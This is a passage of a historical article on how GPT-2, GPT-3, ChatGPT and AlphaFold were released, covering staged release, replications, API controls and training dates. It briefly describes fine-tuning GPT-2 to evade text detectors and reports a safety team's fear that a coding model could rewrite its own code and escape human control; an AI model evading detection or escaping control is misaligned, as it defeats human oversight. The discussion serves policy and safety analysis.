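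An opponent could also make GPT-2's output harder to detect by fine-tuning the model on a particular kind of text. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its detection methods fell from about 84% to 76%. The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing. The output mostly kept to the ideology of the source, and it fooled an existing detector much more often than ordinary GPT-2 text did. However, the detector almost never flagged human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one network of accounts would be good reason for suspicion. The researchers had only a small sample and called these their first experiments.

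OpenAI watched public websites and forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation, to see whether anyone was misusing GPT-2. It found people discussing misuse, mostly soon after the announcement, when GPT-2 was in the news. They showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. By November, OpenAI had still found no sign that anyone was writing code to use GPT-2 for large-scale spam or phishing.

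This method could detect only people who discussed their plans in public. Solaiman and colleagues admit that it would probably miss sophisticated criminals and governments, and mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. For most of the period, the public also had only the smaller versions, so the lack of visible misuse was some evidence about those versions but much weaker evidence of how people would use the full one.

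### Whether the delay kept others from having the same ability

OpenAI expected some researchers to be able to reproduce GPT-2, and said in February that its strategy would limit how many did so at first. The paper described the method, the training text came from public web pages, and anyone could rent the computers needed. One professor told the press that a single person with enough computing power could reproduce the model in a month or two.

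By 20 August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It said that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model, but someone did two days later.

| Date in 2019 | Builders | Model | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover | Training code and smaller models; the largest followed in September |
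| June | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | Attempted copy of the full GPT-2 | A description; he withheld the largest model |
| August | NVIDIA | Megatron, 8.3 billion parameters | Training code, without the weights |
| 22 August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, Brown University | OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Full weights |
| September | Salesforce | CTRL, 1.6 billion parameters | Full weights |

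Grover, which was begun in April and finished by late May, showed how quickly a capable group could move. The researchers trained it on news articles to write a story matching a user's headline and web address. Readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team held back its largest model, as OpenAI had, but gave it to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he checked requesters by searching for their names on Google.

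Connor Leahy, an undergraduate who had hardly used the relevant software before, spent about 200 hours on his copy of GPT-2, using computing time worth about $43,000 that Google gave him free. In June he announced that he would publish the model unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called him and explained the possible misuses in more detail, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. He changed his mind after speaking to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. The researcher thought that publishing GPT-2 itself would do little harm. But he argued that AI laboratories would one day need to be able to delay a truly dangerous system without others mocking or undercutting them, and that Leahy could help establish the habit. Leahy's model turned out to be much weaker than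 the full GPT-2, so withholding it made less practical difference than people supposed at the time.

Gokaslan and Cohen did publish their model, which was slightly worse on standard tests than OpenAI's full version and better than the 774-million-parameter one that OpenAI had released two days before. They used about $500,000 worth of donated computing, most of it on ten attempts, the first of which was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have trained one model for under $10,000. Other estimates of the cost of training GPT-2 were as high as $250,000.

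Google donated the computing, as it had for Leahy. Gokaslan said the reason was commercial. Models of this size were then easier to train on Google's TPU chips than on NVIDIA's GPUs, and Google wanted published research showing this. NVIDIA had the opposite interest, and its Megatron code made such training much easier on GPUs. So while OpenAI was trying to slow the spread of large language models, two much bigger companies had reasons to help people build them.

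Even so, many groups cooperated. Hugging Face, which normally published its models, said in May that it would not release a larger one until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs followed the same schedule, although it thought OpenAI exaggerated the risk. NVIDIA kept Megatron's weights private, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane thinks companies found restraint easier than universities did because they review papers before publication and employ lawyers and public relations staff.

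He estimates that the delay kept malicious people from being able to download something close to the full GPT-2 for four to seven months. The dates support the upper half of that range. Gokaslan and Cohen published their replication 189 days after the announcement, a little over six months. OpenAI kept its own weights private for another 75 days, although a similar model was already public. In November, it acknowledged that larger models were already available and said it had continued in order to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

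It is unknown how much later others would have replicated GPT-2 without the announcement. Some of the replication was a reaction to OpenAI's decision to stage the release. Leahy said that the air of mystery around GPT-2 had made copying it more attractive. The Grover team wanted to study GPT-2, but OpenAI offered them only a restricted demonstration of one of the middle-sized models, so they built their own. Gokaslan and Cohen also wanted access but did not get it. They emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice and got no reply, and OpenAI's policy team had no chance to talk to them before they published.

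### The dispute over withholding GPT-2

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine-learning researchers saw OpenAI's February post as deliberate hype and as a threat to the openness that lets scientists check each other's work. People who worked on AI policy mostly approved of the staged release, even if they did not think GPT-2 especially dangerous.

The charge of hype had some basis. GPT-2 used known methods, and one researcher joked on Twitter that its perplexity was 0.8 lower than the previous record, "So it's dangerous now." OpenAI was also changing from a non-profit into a company that could raise capital, and had briefed journalists before the announcement. But Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly warn about a new risk without also claiming to have made something new, and researchers who compete for credit will notice that claim.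 Perplexity was also a poor measure of what worried OpenAI. A small improvement in predicting words can turn incoherent paragraphs into ones that readers accept, and the Cornell results suggest that readers often accepted GPT-2's.

Others objected that OpenAI had denied access to the people best able to find defences. Zellers thought withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because researchers would have no defence when an adversary built one. Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the delay slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, since models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own text.

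OpenAI's experiments contradict part of this. Its detector based on RoBERTa, which is not designed to generate text, worked better than one of similar size based on GPT-2. Researchers who wanted to train a detector mainly needed examples of GPT-2's writing, not its weights, and in May OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each combination of the four model sizes and two ways of choosing words. But researchers needed the weights to test what happens when someone fine-tunes the full model or chooses words in a different way, and detectors did worst in those cases. For about six months, only OpenAI and the few groups it approved could do that work on the full GPT-2.

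*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* later suggested a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, because outside testers may hesitate to publish unflattering results if the developer can exclude them next time. OpenAI's agreement let it veto publications only on safety grounds, but OpenAI still chose the partners and judged what counted as a safety problem.

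OpenAI's main reply was that withholding GPT-2 was practice for later decisions. In its 2018 charter, it had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published, and in the February post it called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. Cameron told Shevlane that the reasons for withholding the model were partly symbolic. He expected fast progress and thought that if laboratories did not start changing their publication habits while it still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it mattered. Clark told MIT Technology Review that people who build very capable AI will need many historical examples of how to handle such decisions, and that OpenAI was creating one.

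This reply makes it harder to say whether the delay was justified. The delay gained about six months if the aim was to keep convincing fake text out of the wrong hands, though OpenAI's monitoring never found that threat. If the aim was to establish a norm, success depended on what other laboratories did afterwards. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought the staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy, but might matter as a precedent. In March 2019, guests at a dinner held by OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many AI companies as members, could not agree on whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them.

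OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Stability AI similarly planned in 2022 to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's computers before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. A staged release works only while the developer controls the unreleased versions and nobody else can build an equivalent. For GPT-3, which cost far more to train than GPT-2, OpenAI kept the weights private and offered access through an API instead.

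## GPT-3, 2020 to 2022: a delayed paper, then access by API

OpenAI announced GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in a paper on 28 May 2020. Two weeks later it began admitting selected users through an API, and on 18 November 2021 it opened the service to anyone in a supported country. It never published the weights. When training ended is less certain, but the evidence suggests it was between October 2019 and March 2020. A senior member of OpenAI later said that the company had held the paper back.

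### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 predicts the next word, as GPT-2 did, but OpenAI built it on a much larger scale. The largest version, which is what people usually mean by "GPT-3", has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as the full GPT-2. Shevlane cites estimates that training it took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about 124 times GPT-2's total.

Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands of examples to make it do a particular job. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that announced GPT-3, showed that a large enough model often needs only a prompt, the text a user gives it to continue. A prompt might ask for translations from English to French, give "sea otter" with its French equivalent, and end with the word "cheese". If GPT-3 has picked up the pattern, it continues with "fromage". Its weights do not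 change, so it keeps nothing from the prompt afterwards.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), with one example ("one-shot"), and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score was higher than those of models fine-tuned for the task that, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. Larger models tended to gain more from extra examples. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

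GPT-3 also wrote short news articles that people could hardly tell from real ones. Readers identified them correctly about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 because of worries about fake news, and GPT-3 was considerably better at writing it.

### When training ended

Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and OpenAI used pages from 2016 to 2019. An OpenAI help article gives a more exact end date for the training data of three smaller GPT-3 models, "Up to Oct 2019". The largest model presumably learned from the same data, because Brown and colleagues trained the smaller ones to compare with it. If so, its training ended no earlier than 1 October 2019.

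It probably ended some weeks later than that, because OpenAI still had to filter the text and train the model. A common approximation for the number of operations in training is six times the number of parameters, $N$, times the number of tokens, $D$. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model reads. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion of them, so

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23}$$

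which agrees with the estimate above. Suppose each of OpenAI's chips performed 25 trillion useful operations a second, a plausible rate for the hardware of the time. The training would then have taken about 15 days on 10,000 chips, or 73 days on 2,000. An end date in October 2019 is possible, but only if OpenAI started almost as soon as it had the data and used a very large number of chips.

GPT-3's training had ended by 28 May 2020, when the paper came out. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee whose recollections also help to date GPT-2, told Shevlane that it ended earlier. "GPT-3 existed for a long time before the paper came out," he said. "We delayed the paper." He said the delay lasted months. If it lasted at least two, training ended by 28 March 2020. As with GPT-2, this is one person's recollection, and he did not say whether he was counting from the end of training or from an earlier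 point when the model already worked.

Cameron also said that researchers at OpenAI built an internal API, "probably" in early January 2020, because they had noticed that they learned more about their models when more colleagues tried them. He did not specify which model the staff used, referring only to "our bigger models". Brown and colleagues also trained a version with 13 billion parameters, almost nine times the size of GPT-2, and OpenAI could have started with that one. January 2020 is therefore a reasonable date for the first internal use of some GPT-3 model outside the team that built it, but it does not establish that the 175-billion-parameter version had finished training by then.

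Shevlane wrote in February 2022 that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 "around two years" earlier. Exactly two years earlier would be February 2020, but the rounded figure would also fit a date several months before that. He may have got the figure from the same interviews, so it adds little to what Cameron told him.

Dario Amodei, another insider, wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a press statement with the same title as the paper, that OpenAI had set out to build a model ten times larger than any before it. He was more likely using the comparison in the finished paper than recalling the original plan. Taken literally, his remark would suggest a later date, because the largest earlier model of the same general kind was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters, which Microsoft did not announce until February 2020. In the autumn of 2019 the record was 11 billion, which would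 have made GPT-3 sixteen times larger. If OpenAI had chosen its target after seeing Turing-NLG, it would have had less than four months to train the model, test it and write a long paper.

TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025), an online summary of an interview with OpenAI's co-founder and president, describes him and his colleagues driving to offices around San Francisco in early 2020 to find people willing to try the GPT-3 API. Its dates are unreliable, since it also places the API's June launch in early 2020. If the visits did begin that early, a few outsiders saw GPT-3 before the paper appeared.

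The best-supported range for the end of training is therefore 1 October 2019 to 28 March 2020, which puts the announcement 61 to 240 days later. Without Cameron's account, the range extends to 28 May and the minimum lag falls to zero.

### How much of the wait was deliberate

In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study of how GPT-3 and eight similar models spread among developers, Ben Cottier tried to separate deliberate delay in publishing the GPT-3 paper from the time needed to prepare it. His best guess was that training ended in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out. He allowed about three months for testing the model and writing up the results, which left four months of deliberate delay.

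Cottier called this a low-confidence estimate. The three months came from his intuition about how long such work takes. The October date came from a database whose entries, he warns, are incomplete and whose sources are not necessarily the best available. That date is also hard to reconcile with training data that runs up to the same month. If training ended at the end of November instead, the same method gives a delay of three months, and if it ended at the end of January, one month. Three months may also be too short for the work between training and a paper. Cottier found that Meta took about four months for a later model, OPT-175B.

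OpenAI had plenty to do. The team tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on more than two dozen existing sets of questions and several new ones, with different numbers of examples. It recruited people to judge the news articles GPT-3 wrote. It also had to check whether the training data contained any of the test questions, since many of them are on the web. OpenAI had tried to remove these overlaps, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The team instead compared GPT-3's scores on questions that might have been in the training data with its scores on the rest, and marked or left out results that looked inflated.

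Cameron attributed the remaining delay to concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's. Many people who worry about AGI fear that developers will build it before anyone knows how to make it safe. On this view, an impressive result can do harm even if nobody misuses the model, because it encourages other laboratories to build larger ones. Delaying the paper was one way to respond to this concern. Cameron said the team also deliberately wrote "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and discussion of the model's weaknesses, with few prominent samples of its writing. OpenAI had published a blog post for GPT-2, but it did not publish one for this paper and left the authors to announce it on Twitter.

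He did not think the delay had achieved much. "But it's months, it doesn't really count," he told Shevlane. The wait was also stressful, because another laboratory could have published first and taken the credit.

Other developers were probably not that close behind. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 or its earlier research on the benefits of larger models, another developer would have taken about six months longer to reach a similar result, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. DeepMind was already working on larger language models, but one of its researchers told him that GPT-3 gave the company an extra push. The earliest comparable model he found from another developer became public a year after GPT-3. OpenAI could probably have waited longer without losing its lead, though it couldn't have been sure of that in the spring of 2020.

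Connor Leahy, who had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, thought that the harm came from publishing the paper at all. He told Shevlane that serious researchers had regarded making models bigger as a rather silly way to do research, and that this had slowed progress until OpenAI showed how well it worked. He called the result potentially "one of the most dangerous things anyone has done". Cottier's estimate that GPT-3 brought forward similar work at DeepMind and Google by about six months, again with a range of 1 to 18, gives this view some support. A delay of a few months would have postponed that effect, but other laboratories would have reacted in much the same way when the paper appeared.

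OpenAI also had a product to prepare. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, and Cameron said that showing OpenAI could make money helped the relationship. Soon after researchers built the internal API, people began to think that customers might pay for it. But the model was slow. According to TBPN Digest, it initially took 150 to 250 milliseconds to produce each token, and engineers reduced this to about 50 before the service went live. That would have cut the time for a 200-token passage from 30–50 seconds to about 10. The paper came out only 14 days before the API, which suggests that OpenAI coordinated the two, but Cameron did not give coordination as a reason for the delay.

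### From selected users to everyone

On 11 June 2020, according to Wikipedia, OpenAI invited people to request access to the API. OpenAI called this a private beta, an unfinished version for early customers, and chose whom to admit from a waitlist. On 22 September, Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Microsoft could then build the model itself into its products, while other customers still had to send requests to OpenAI's computers. OpenAI removed the waitlist on 18 November 2021, crediting improvements in its safeguards.

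The lags in the table assume that training ended between 1 October 2019 and 28 March 2020.

| Milestone | Date | Days after the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 28 May 2020 | 61–240 |
| First outside access (private beta) | 11 June 2020 | 75–254 |
| Licence to Microsoft | 22 September 2020 | 178–357 |
| Open access | 18 November 2021 | 600–779 |
| Publication of weights | Never | More than six and a half years so far |

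If training ended on 1 December 2019, for example, OpenAI announced GPT-3 about half a year after training and opened it to everyone after nearly two years. For most of that time, 525 days, GPT-3 was in a private beta, when anyone could read about it but only people OpenAI approved could use it.

The announcement attracted much less notice than GPT-2's had. Shevlane found that worldwide Google searches for "GPT-3" peaked in the week of 19 to 25 July 2020, almost two months after the paper. He also collected about 63,000 tweets from 12 to 22 July that mentioned the model. They rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. The most popular were from early users of the API, showing that GPT-3 could write working computer code. On 29 July, in *16 Minutes on the News #37*, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Chen and Chokshi (2020) likewise attributed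 the excitement to the newly available API.

The dull paper therefore drew little attention to GPT-3 for about seven weeks, until OpenAI's own product changed that. People without access learned more from watching others use GPT-3 than they had in the weeks after the results were published on 28 May. So the lag to announcement understates how long most interested people went without knowing about GPT-3, even though anyone with an internet connection could read the paper.

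Some people inside OpenAI opposed launching the API. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a guide to the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book about the company, reports that the safety team worried about GPT-3's skill at writing code. They feared that a model that coded well might eventually rewrite its own code and escape human control. GPT-3 was nowhere near able to do this and could not reliably write more than short pieces of code. OpenAI launched the API in June 2020 even though not everyone there agreed that the model was safe. Amodei and several colleagues left around the end of the year and founded Anthropic.

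### How an API changes release

Robin, another OpenAI employee whom Shevlane interviewed under a pseudonym, saw the API as "some unfinished business from GPT-2". This time OpenAI could change the rules as it learned how people were using the model.

Shevlane describes how access through the API worked. Users could type a prompt into a web page, or write software that sent prompts to GPT-3 and used the replies. Developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product based on the model. The products OpenAI rejected included those that posted on social media, produced political or sexual material, or dealt with people in sensitive situations such as psychiatric care. OpenAI also rejected products that gave the public unrestricted use of GPT-3, because people could have used them to avoid the other rules. Staff sometimes asked a developer for test accounts and tried to misuse the product.

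The API also let OpenAI see what people were writing. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for staff to read, so OpenAI used other programs to look for forbidden material, with some success. In April 2021 OpenAI found that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children, and it asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players complained that the filter also blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

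OpenAI could not detect other misuse from API activity alone. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether GPT-3 could pass as a human blogger. He had no access, so a doctoral student who did ran his prompts. Porr supplied a title, a summary and a few opening sentences, picked the best of five to ten continuations, and posted roughly one article a day with very little editing. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. He chose to stop after two weeks, and OpenAI had not noticed. Generating a self-help article broke no rule, and Porr's use became deceptive only when he published the articles as his own, which OpenAI could not see. His experiment also shows that the waitlist controlled who had an account but did not prevent account holders from running prompts for other people.

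The API gave OpenAI much finer control over GPT-3 than it had over GPT-2. With staged release, OpenAI could only withhold a whole model, including its harmless uses. With an API, it could permit a translation tool and refuse a propaganda tool even though both ran on the same model. It could also make GPT-3 harder to copy. A user who collects enough of a model's output can train another model to imitate it, and seeing the probability GPT-3 gave to every possible next word would have made this easier. OpenAI showed users only the top five probabilities by default and limited how much text they could generate.

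GPT-3 suited API access because users could adapt it with a prompt. Earlier models usually needed fine-tuning, for which developers wanted their own copy. Leahy estimated that the hardware to run a model of GPT-3's size would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so an API was the only practical way for most researchers to use it. Tech Brew's *On OpenAI's 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020) quotes Brockman describing GPT-3 and the API as OpenAI's first general-purpose system that was ready for commercial use. The same controls that limited misuse also let OpenAI charge for access, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each purpose influenced the decision.

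OpenAI has since used its control of the API to withdraw GPT-3. It retired the later versions of its largest GPT-3 model on 4 January 2024, according to LLM Reference's *text-davinci*, a third-party listing. OpenAI's documentation for *davinci-002* describes that model as the replacement for the original versions. Its knowledge extends to September 2021, so it cannot be the model that OpenAI finished training before the 2020 paper. Researchers had more than two years of open access to the GPT-3 family, but they can no longer repeat their experiments on GPT-3 as they can with GPT-2, which anyone can still download.

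The risk of misuse can hardly explain why GPT-3's weights are still private. Epoch AI's *GPT-3 175B (davinci)* lists the model as able to complete software tasks that take a person about 9 seconds, compared with more than 17 hours for the best model in the same listing. GPT-3 scores 9% on a set of school mathematics problems, while the best score is 95%. Far stronger models are now free to download. OpenAI could publish GPT-3 without adding much to what criminals can already do, but it has little commercial reason to.

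### How long others took to build an equivalent

OpenAI could use the API to control how people used GPT-3 only until someone published a similar model without such restrictions. GPT-2 had an open equivalent 189 days after its announcement. An open equivalent of GPT-3 took nearly four times as long, mainly because of the cost of computing. Cottier estimated that OpenAI's final training run cost about $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million, and that failed runs and preliminary experiments brought the total to around $49 million. For GPT-3-like models in general, he estimated that computing made up about 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries.

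Leahy had trained his copy of GPT-2 more or less alone, on computers that Google lent him. In 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to replicate GPT-3. He now favoured publishing such models so that researchers with little money could study their dangers. GPT-3 was too big for one chip, and dividing it among many required engineering that he could not have done by himself. The group managed this fairly well with about ten people, but Google could not spare enough computing time, and by December 2020 the volunteers were ready to give up.

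CoreWeave, a company that had mined cryptocurrency and was starting to rent out computers, offered EleutherAI free use of its GPUs in return for testing the hardware. A worldwide chip shortage delayed CoreWeave's orders, and in April 2021 hundreds of GPUs had still not arrived. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters that summer. In February 2022 it released one with 20 billion, which was still less than an eighth of the size of GPT-3.

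Large companies did not have this problem. Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced a comparable model in May 2021, and others in China, Israel and the United States soon did the same. DeepMind had trained one, Gopher, before the end of 2020, but did not announce it for a year. Cameron had thought that the cost of computing would protect GPT-3 for "a year, at best", and he was about right for other large developers. However, none of these companies published the weights, so people who wanted their own copy still could not get one. AI21 Labs offered its model through an API with rules much like OpenAI's.

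Meta was the first to deliberately replicate GPT-3 and share the result. It released OPT-175B, which has the same number of parameters, in May 2022. Cottier counts this as 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B, the largest OPT model, only to researchers who applied and could show relevant publications. In July, BigScience, an international research project, published the weights of BLOOM, a model of similar size, for anyone to download. French public agencies had provided about €3 million of computing time for BLOOM. In November 2022, Cottier still thought it unlikely that any freely downloadable model was clearly better than GPT-3.

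By then, a model like GPT-3 cost much less to build. Cottier estimated that Meta's final training run cost $1.7 million, about a seventh of what OpenAI's had cost, mainly because of better chips. Other developers had also published software for dividing large models among many machines, including NVIDIA's Megatron, which Meta used. The high cost of training therefore gave OpenAI a period when its API was the main way to use such a model, but this advantage shrank each year that OpenAI did not train something bigger.

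### GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT

OpenAI kept changing the models behind the API, and by 2022 it had a new series called GPT-3.5. According to OpenAI's help article, the training data for two models in the series, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, ran to June 2021, 20 months later than the data for the smaller GPT-3 models. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it said it had fine-tuned the chatbot from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. If "early 2022" means January to March, OpenAI had the underlying model for 244 to 333 days before it released ChatGPT.

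This interval starts at the end of the underlying model's training. OpenAI then trained the chatbot to hold conversations and has not said exactly when it finished, so the lag for the finished ChatGPT is shorter by an unknown amount. Paying customers could use the technology before November, because OpenAI had offered text-davinci-002 through its API since the spring. For them, the lag was at most a few months.

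In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman said that OpenAI already had GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT. GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022, and staff who had used it saw only the flaws in GPT-3.5 and found it hard to believe that anyone would want the older model. OpenAI had paid about 200 people to test the chatbot before release. Brockman saw the launch mainly as a chance to get the systems for serving a chatbot working before GPT-4 came out. He expected GPT-4 to be the model that attracted the public, but demand for ChatGPT overwhelmed OpenAI's systems, including login.

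## AlphaFold, 2018 to 2022: dated by a blind competition, then opened to all

DeepMind entered AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in an international contest in 2018. It entered an entirely new version, AlphaFold 2, in 2020. The contest's deadlines make the dates for both versions more certain than the date for GPT-3, which relies on one employee's memory. DeepMind finished training AlphaFold 2 sometime between 18 May and 21 August 2020 and announced it on 30 November. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but anyone could download AlphaFold 2 from 15 July 2021.

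### Proteins and the CASP contest

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, folded into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists want to know it when they study a disease or design a drug. They can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, quickly and cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take years. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the post that announced the second version, reported 180 million known sequences and about 170,000 known shapes. Scientists had tried for half a century to calculate the shape from the sequence.

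In the early 1990s several groups thought they were close to solving protein structure prediction, but some may have "predicted" structures they already knew, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). In 1994 the biologist John Moult and others therefore started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years. Laboratories give CASP the sequences of proteins whose structures they have not yet published. Teams predict the structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing which team made which. The contest is deliberately difficult, and *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a randomly chosen new structure would usually be easier to predict than a CASP protein.

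Teams have about three weeks to predict each protein's structure. In 2018, for example, CASP released the first sequence on 1 May and required predictions by 21 May. The model behind a prediction must therefore have finished training by that protein's deadline.

CASP's main score is the global distance test (GDT), which lays the predicted chain over the real one and measures how many amino acids are close to their true positions. If $P_k$ is the percentage within $k$ ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom), then

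$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Lupas and colleagues explain that a score of about 20 means a largely random shape and about 50 means the overall shape is right. Above 80, more and more of the details are right. Moult considers a score of about 90 as good as an experimental result.

### AlphaFold 1

The first AlphaFold used evolutionary evidence to predict a protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, because the two still have to fit together. Positions that change together across many related proteins are therefore probably close in space. DeepMind trained a neural network to use a set of related sequences to estimate how likely each possible distance was between every pair of amino acids.

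A separate procedure then searched for a shape that matched these estimates. For a shape $x$ that puts amino acids $i$ and $j$ at a distance of $d_{ij}(x)$, it tried to minimise

$$V(x) = -\sum_{i,j} \ln P\big(d_{ij}(x)\big)$$

along with some corrections, such as a penalty for atoms that overlap. The program started with a rough shape and adjusted the angles of the chain in small steps, each of which lowered $V$.

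In the 2018 contest, CASP13, AlphaFold competed against 97 other groups. Assessors split the proteins into compact sections called domains, and 43 of these had little or no resemblance to any known structure. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) reports that AlphaFold predicted 24 of the 43 with high accuracy, while the next best method predicted 14. CASP closed its regular season on 31 July and made the results public just before a conference that opened on 1 December. The version that made the last predictions had therefore existed for at least four months when the public learned of it. There is no useful earliest date for the end of its training, so the maximum lag is unknown.

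*Nature* received the full description, a paper by Senior and colleagues, on 2 April 2019 and published it on 15 January 2020, 288 days later and more than 13 months after the conference. DeepMind released code with the paper, but biologists could use it only on the proteins from the 2018 contest, because the company left out the part that prepares a new sequence for the network. DeepMind said that part depended too heavily on internal systems. The ideas spread anyway, and by 2020 public prediction websites were about as accurate as AlphaFold 1.

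### How DeepMind built and trained AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 shares little with its predecessor except the name and the use of related sequences. It keeps two tables, one of the related sequences and one describing how each pair of amino acids is placed relative to each other. The network repeatedly uses each table to improve the other. It also considers amino acids three at a time, because in any real structure the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The last part of the network converts the tables into positions in space, and the whole network then runs again on its own output. DeepMind trained all these parts together to get the final shape right, whereas it had trained AlphaFold 1's network only to predict distances.

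*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the main training stage took about a week and fine-tuning about four more days, on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. DeepMind first had to train a model to predict the shapes of about 356,000 proteins whose structures nobody knew. It kept the predictions with the highest confidence and trained the final model from scratch on a mixture of these and real structures. Two runs of 11 days would take about 22 days, which fits the "few weeks" in DeepMind's announcement.

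AlphaFold 2's training ended more than two years after its data cutoff, so the cutoff doesn't help date the model. DeepMind trained it only on structures published by 30 April 2018, the day before the 2018 contest began. The team probably chose that date so it could test new models on the 2018 proteins without training them on those proteins' structures.

### Training during the contest

The pandemic delayed the 2020 contest, CASP14. CASP released the first proteins on 18 May instead of in mid-April and closed the regular season on 21 August.

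*Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind kept changing the system during those three months. Each week a different researcher ran it and checked the predictions. AlphaFold 2 estimates its own accuracy, so the researcher could see which predictions were doubtful and look for the cause before the deadline.

One of the hardest proteins was an enzyme, 2,180 amino acids long, from a virus that infects bacteria. DeepMind had trained the network on pieces of only 256 amino acids, and when the team ran the whole chain, parts of it came out badly folded or hardly folded at all. For the contest, the researchers worked around this by hand, predicting sections of the enzyme separately and giving the results back to the network as a guide for the full chain. They then found that fine-tuning the network on pieces of 384 amino acids mostly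 solved the problem, and they used the improved "Final system" for two of the later proteins and for all of those at the end of the contest.

This dates the end of AlphaFold 2's training to within about three months. The final system did not exist on 18 May, because the team developed it in response to a protein from the contest, and it was finished by 21 August, when the last predictions were due. The published training method includes the same fine-tuning on longer pieces, so this was the version that DeepMind later described and released. The announcement on 30 November came 101 to 196 days after training ended.

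An earlier version was already very accurate when the contest began. The first predictions were due around 8 June, so DeepMind probably had a system of roughly this quality at least 25 weeks before it announced AlphaFold 2.

### The results

AlphaFold 2's median GDT score was 92.4, and on the hardest proteins it was 87.0. The best predictions for hard proteins had scored around 40 for years before rising to just over 60 in 2018. CASP's press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), reported that about two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions scored above 90, where the remaining differences are about as large as experimental errors. The typical error in the position of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

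The researchers intervened manually in only a few cases, so their corrections had little effect on these scores. On the viral enzyme, the sections of their hand-built prediction scored 85.4 on average, and the final system later scored 86.5 without manual intervention. The contest is therefore good evidence of what outsiders could eventually do with the program.

### What outsiders saw before the announcement

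In March 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading, DeepMind released structures predicted by an early version of AlphaFold 2 for several little-studied proteins of the new coronavirus. Scientists at the Francis Crick Institute in London reviewed them before release. Experiments later confirmed the prediction for one of these proteins, ORF3a. Researchers could use the structures straight away, but only DeepMind could choose the proteins and run the program, so this counts as use without access.

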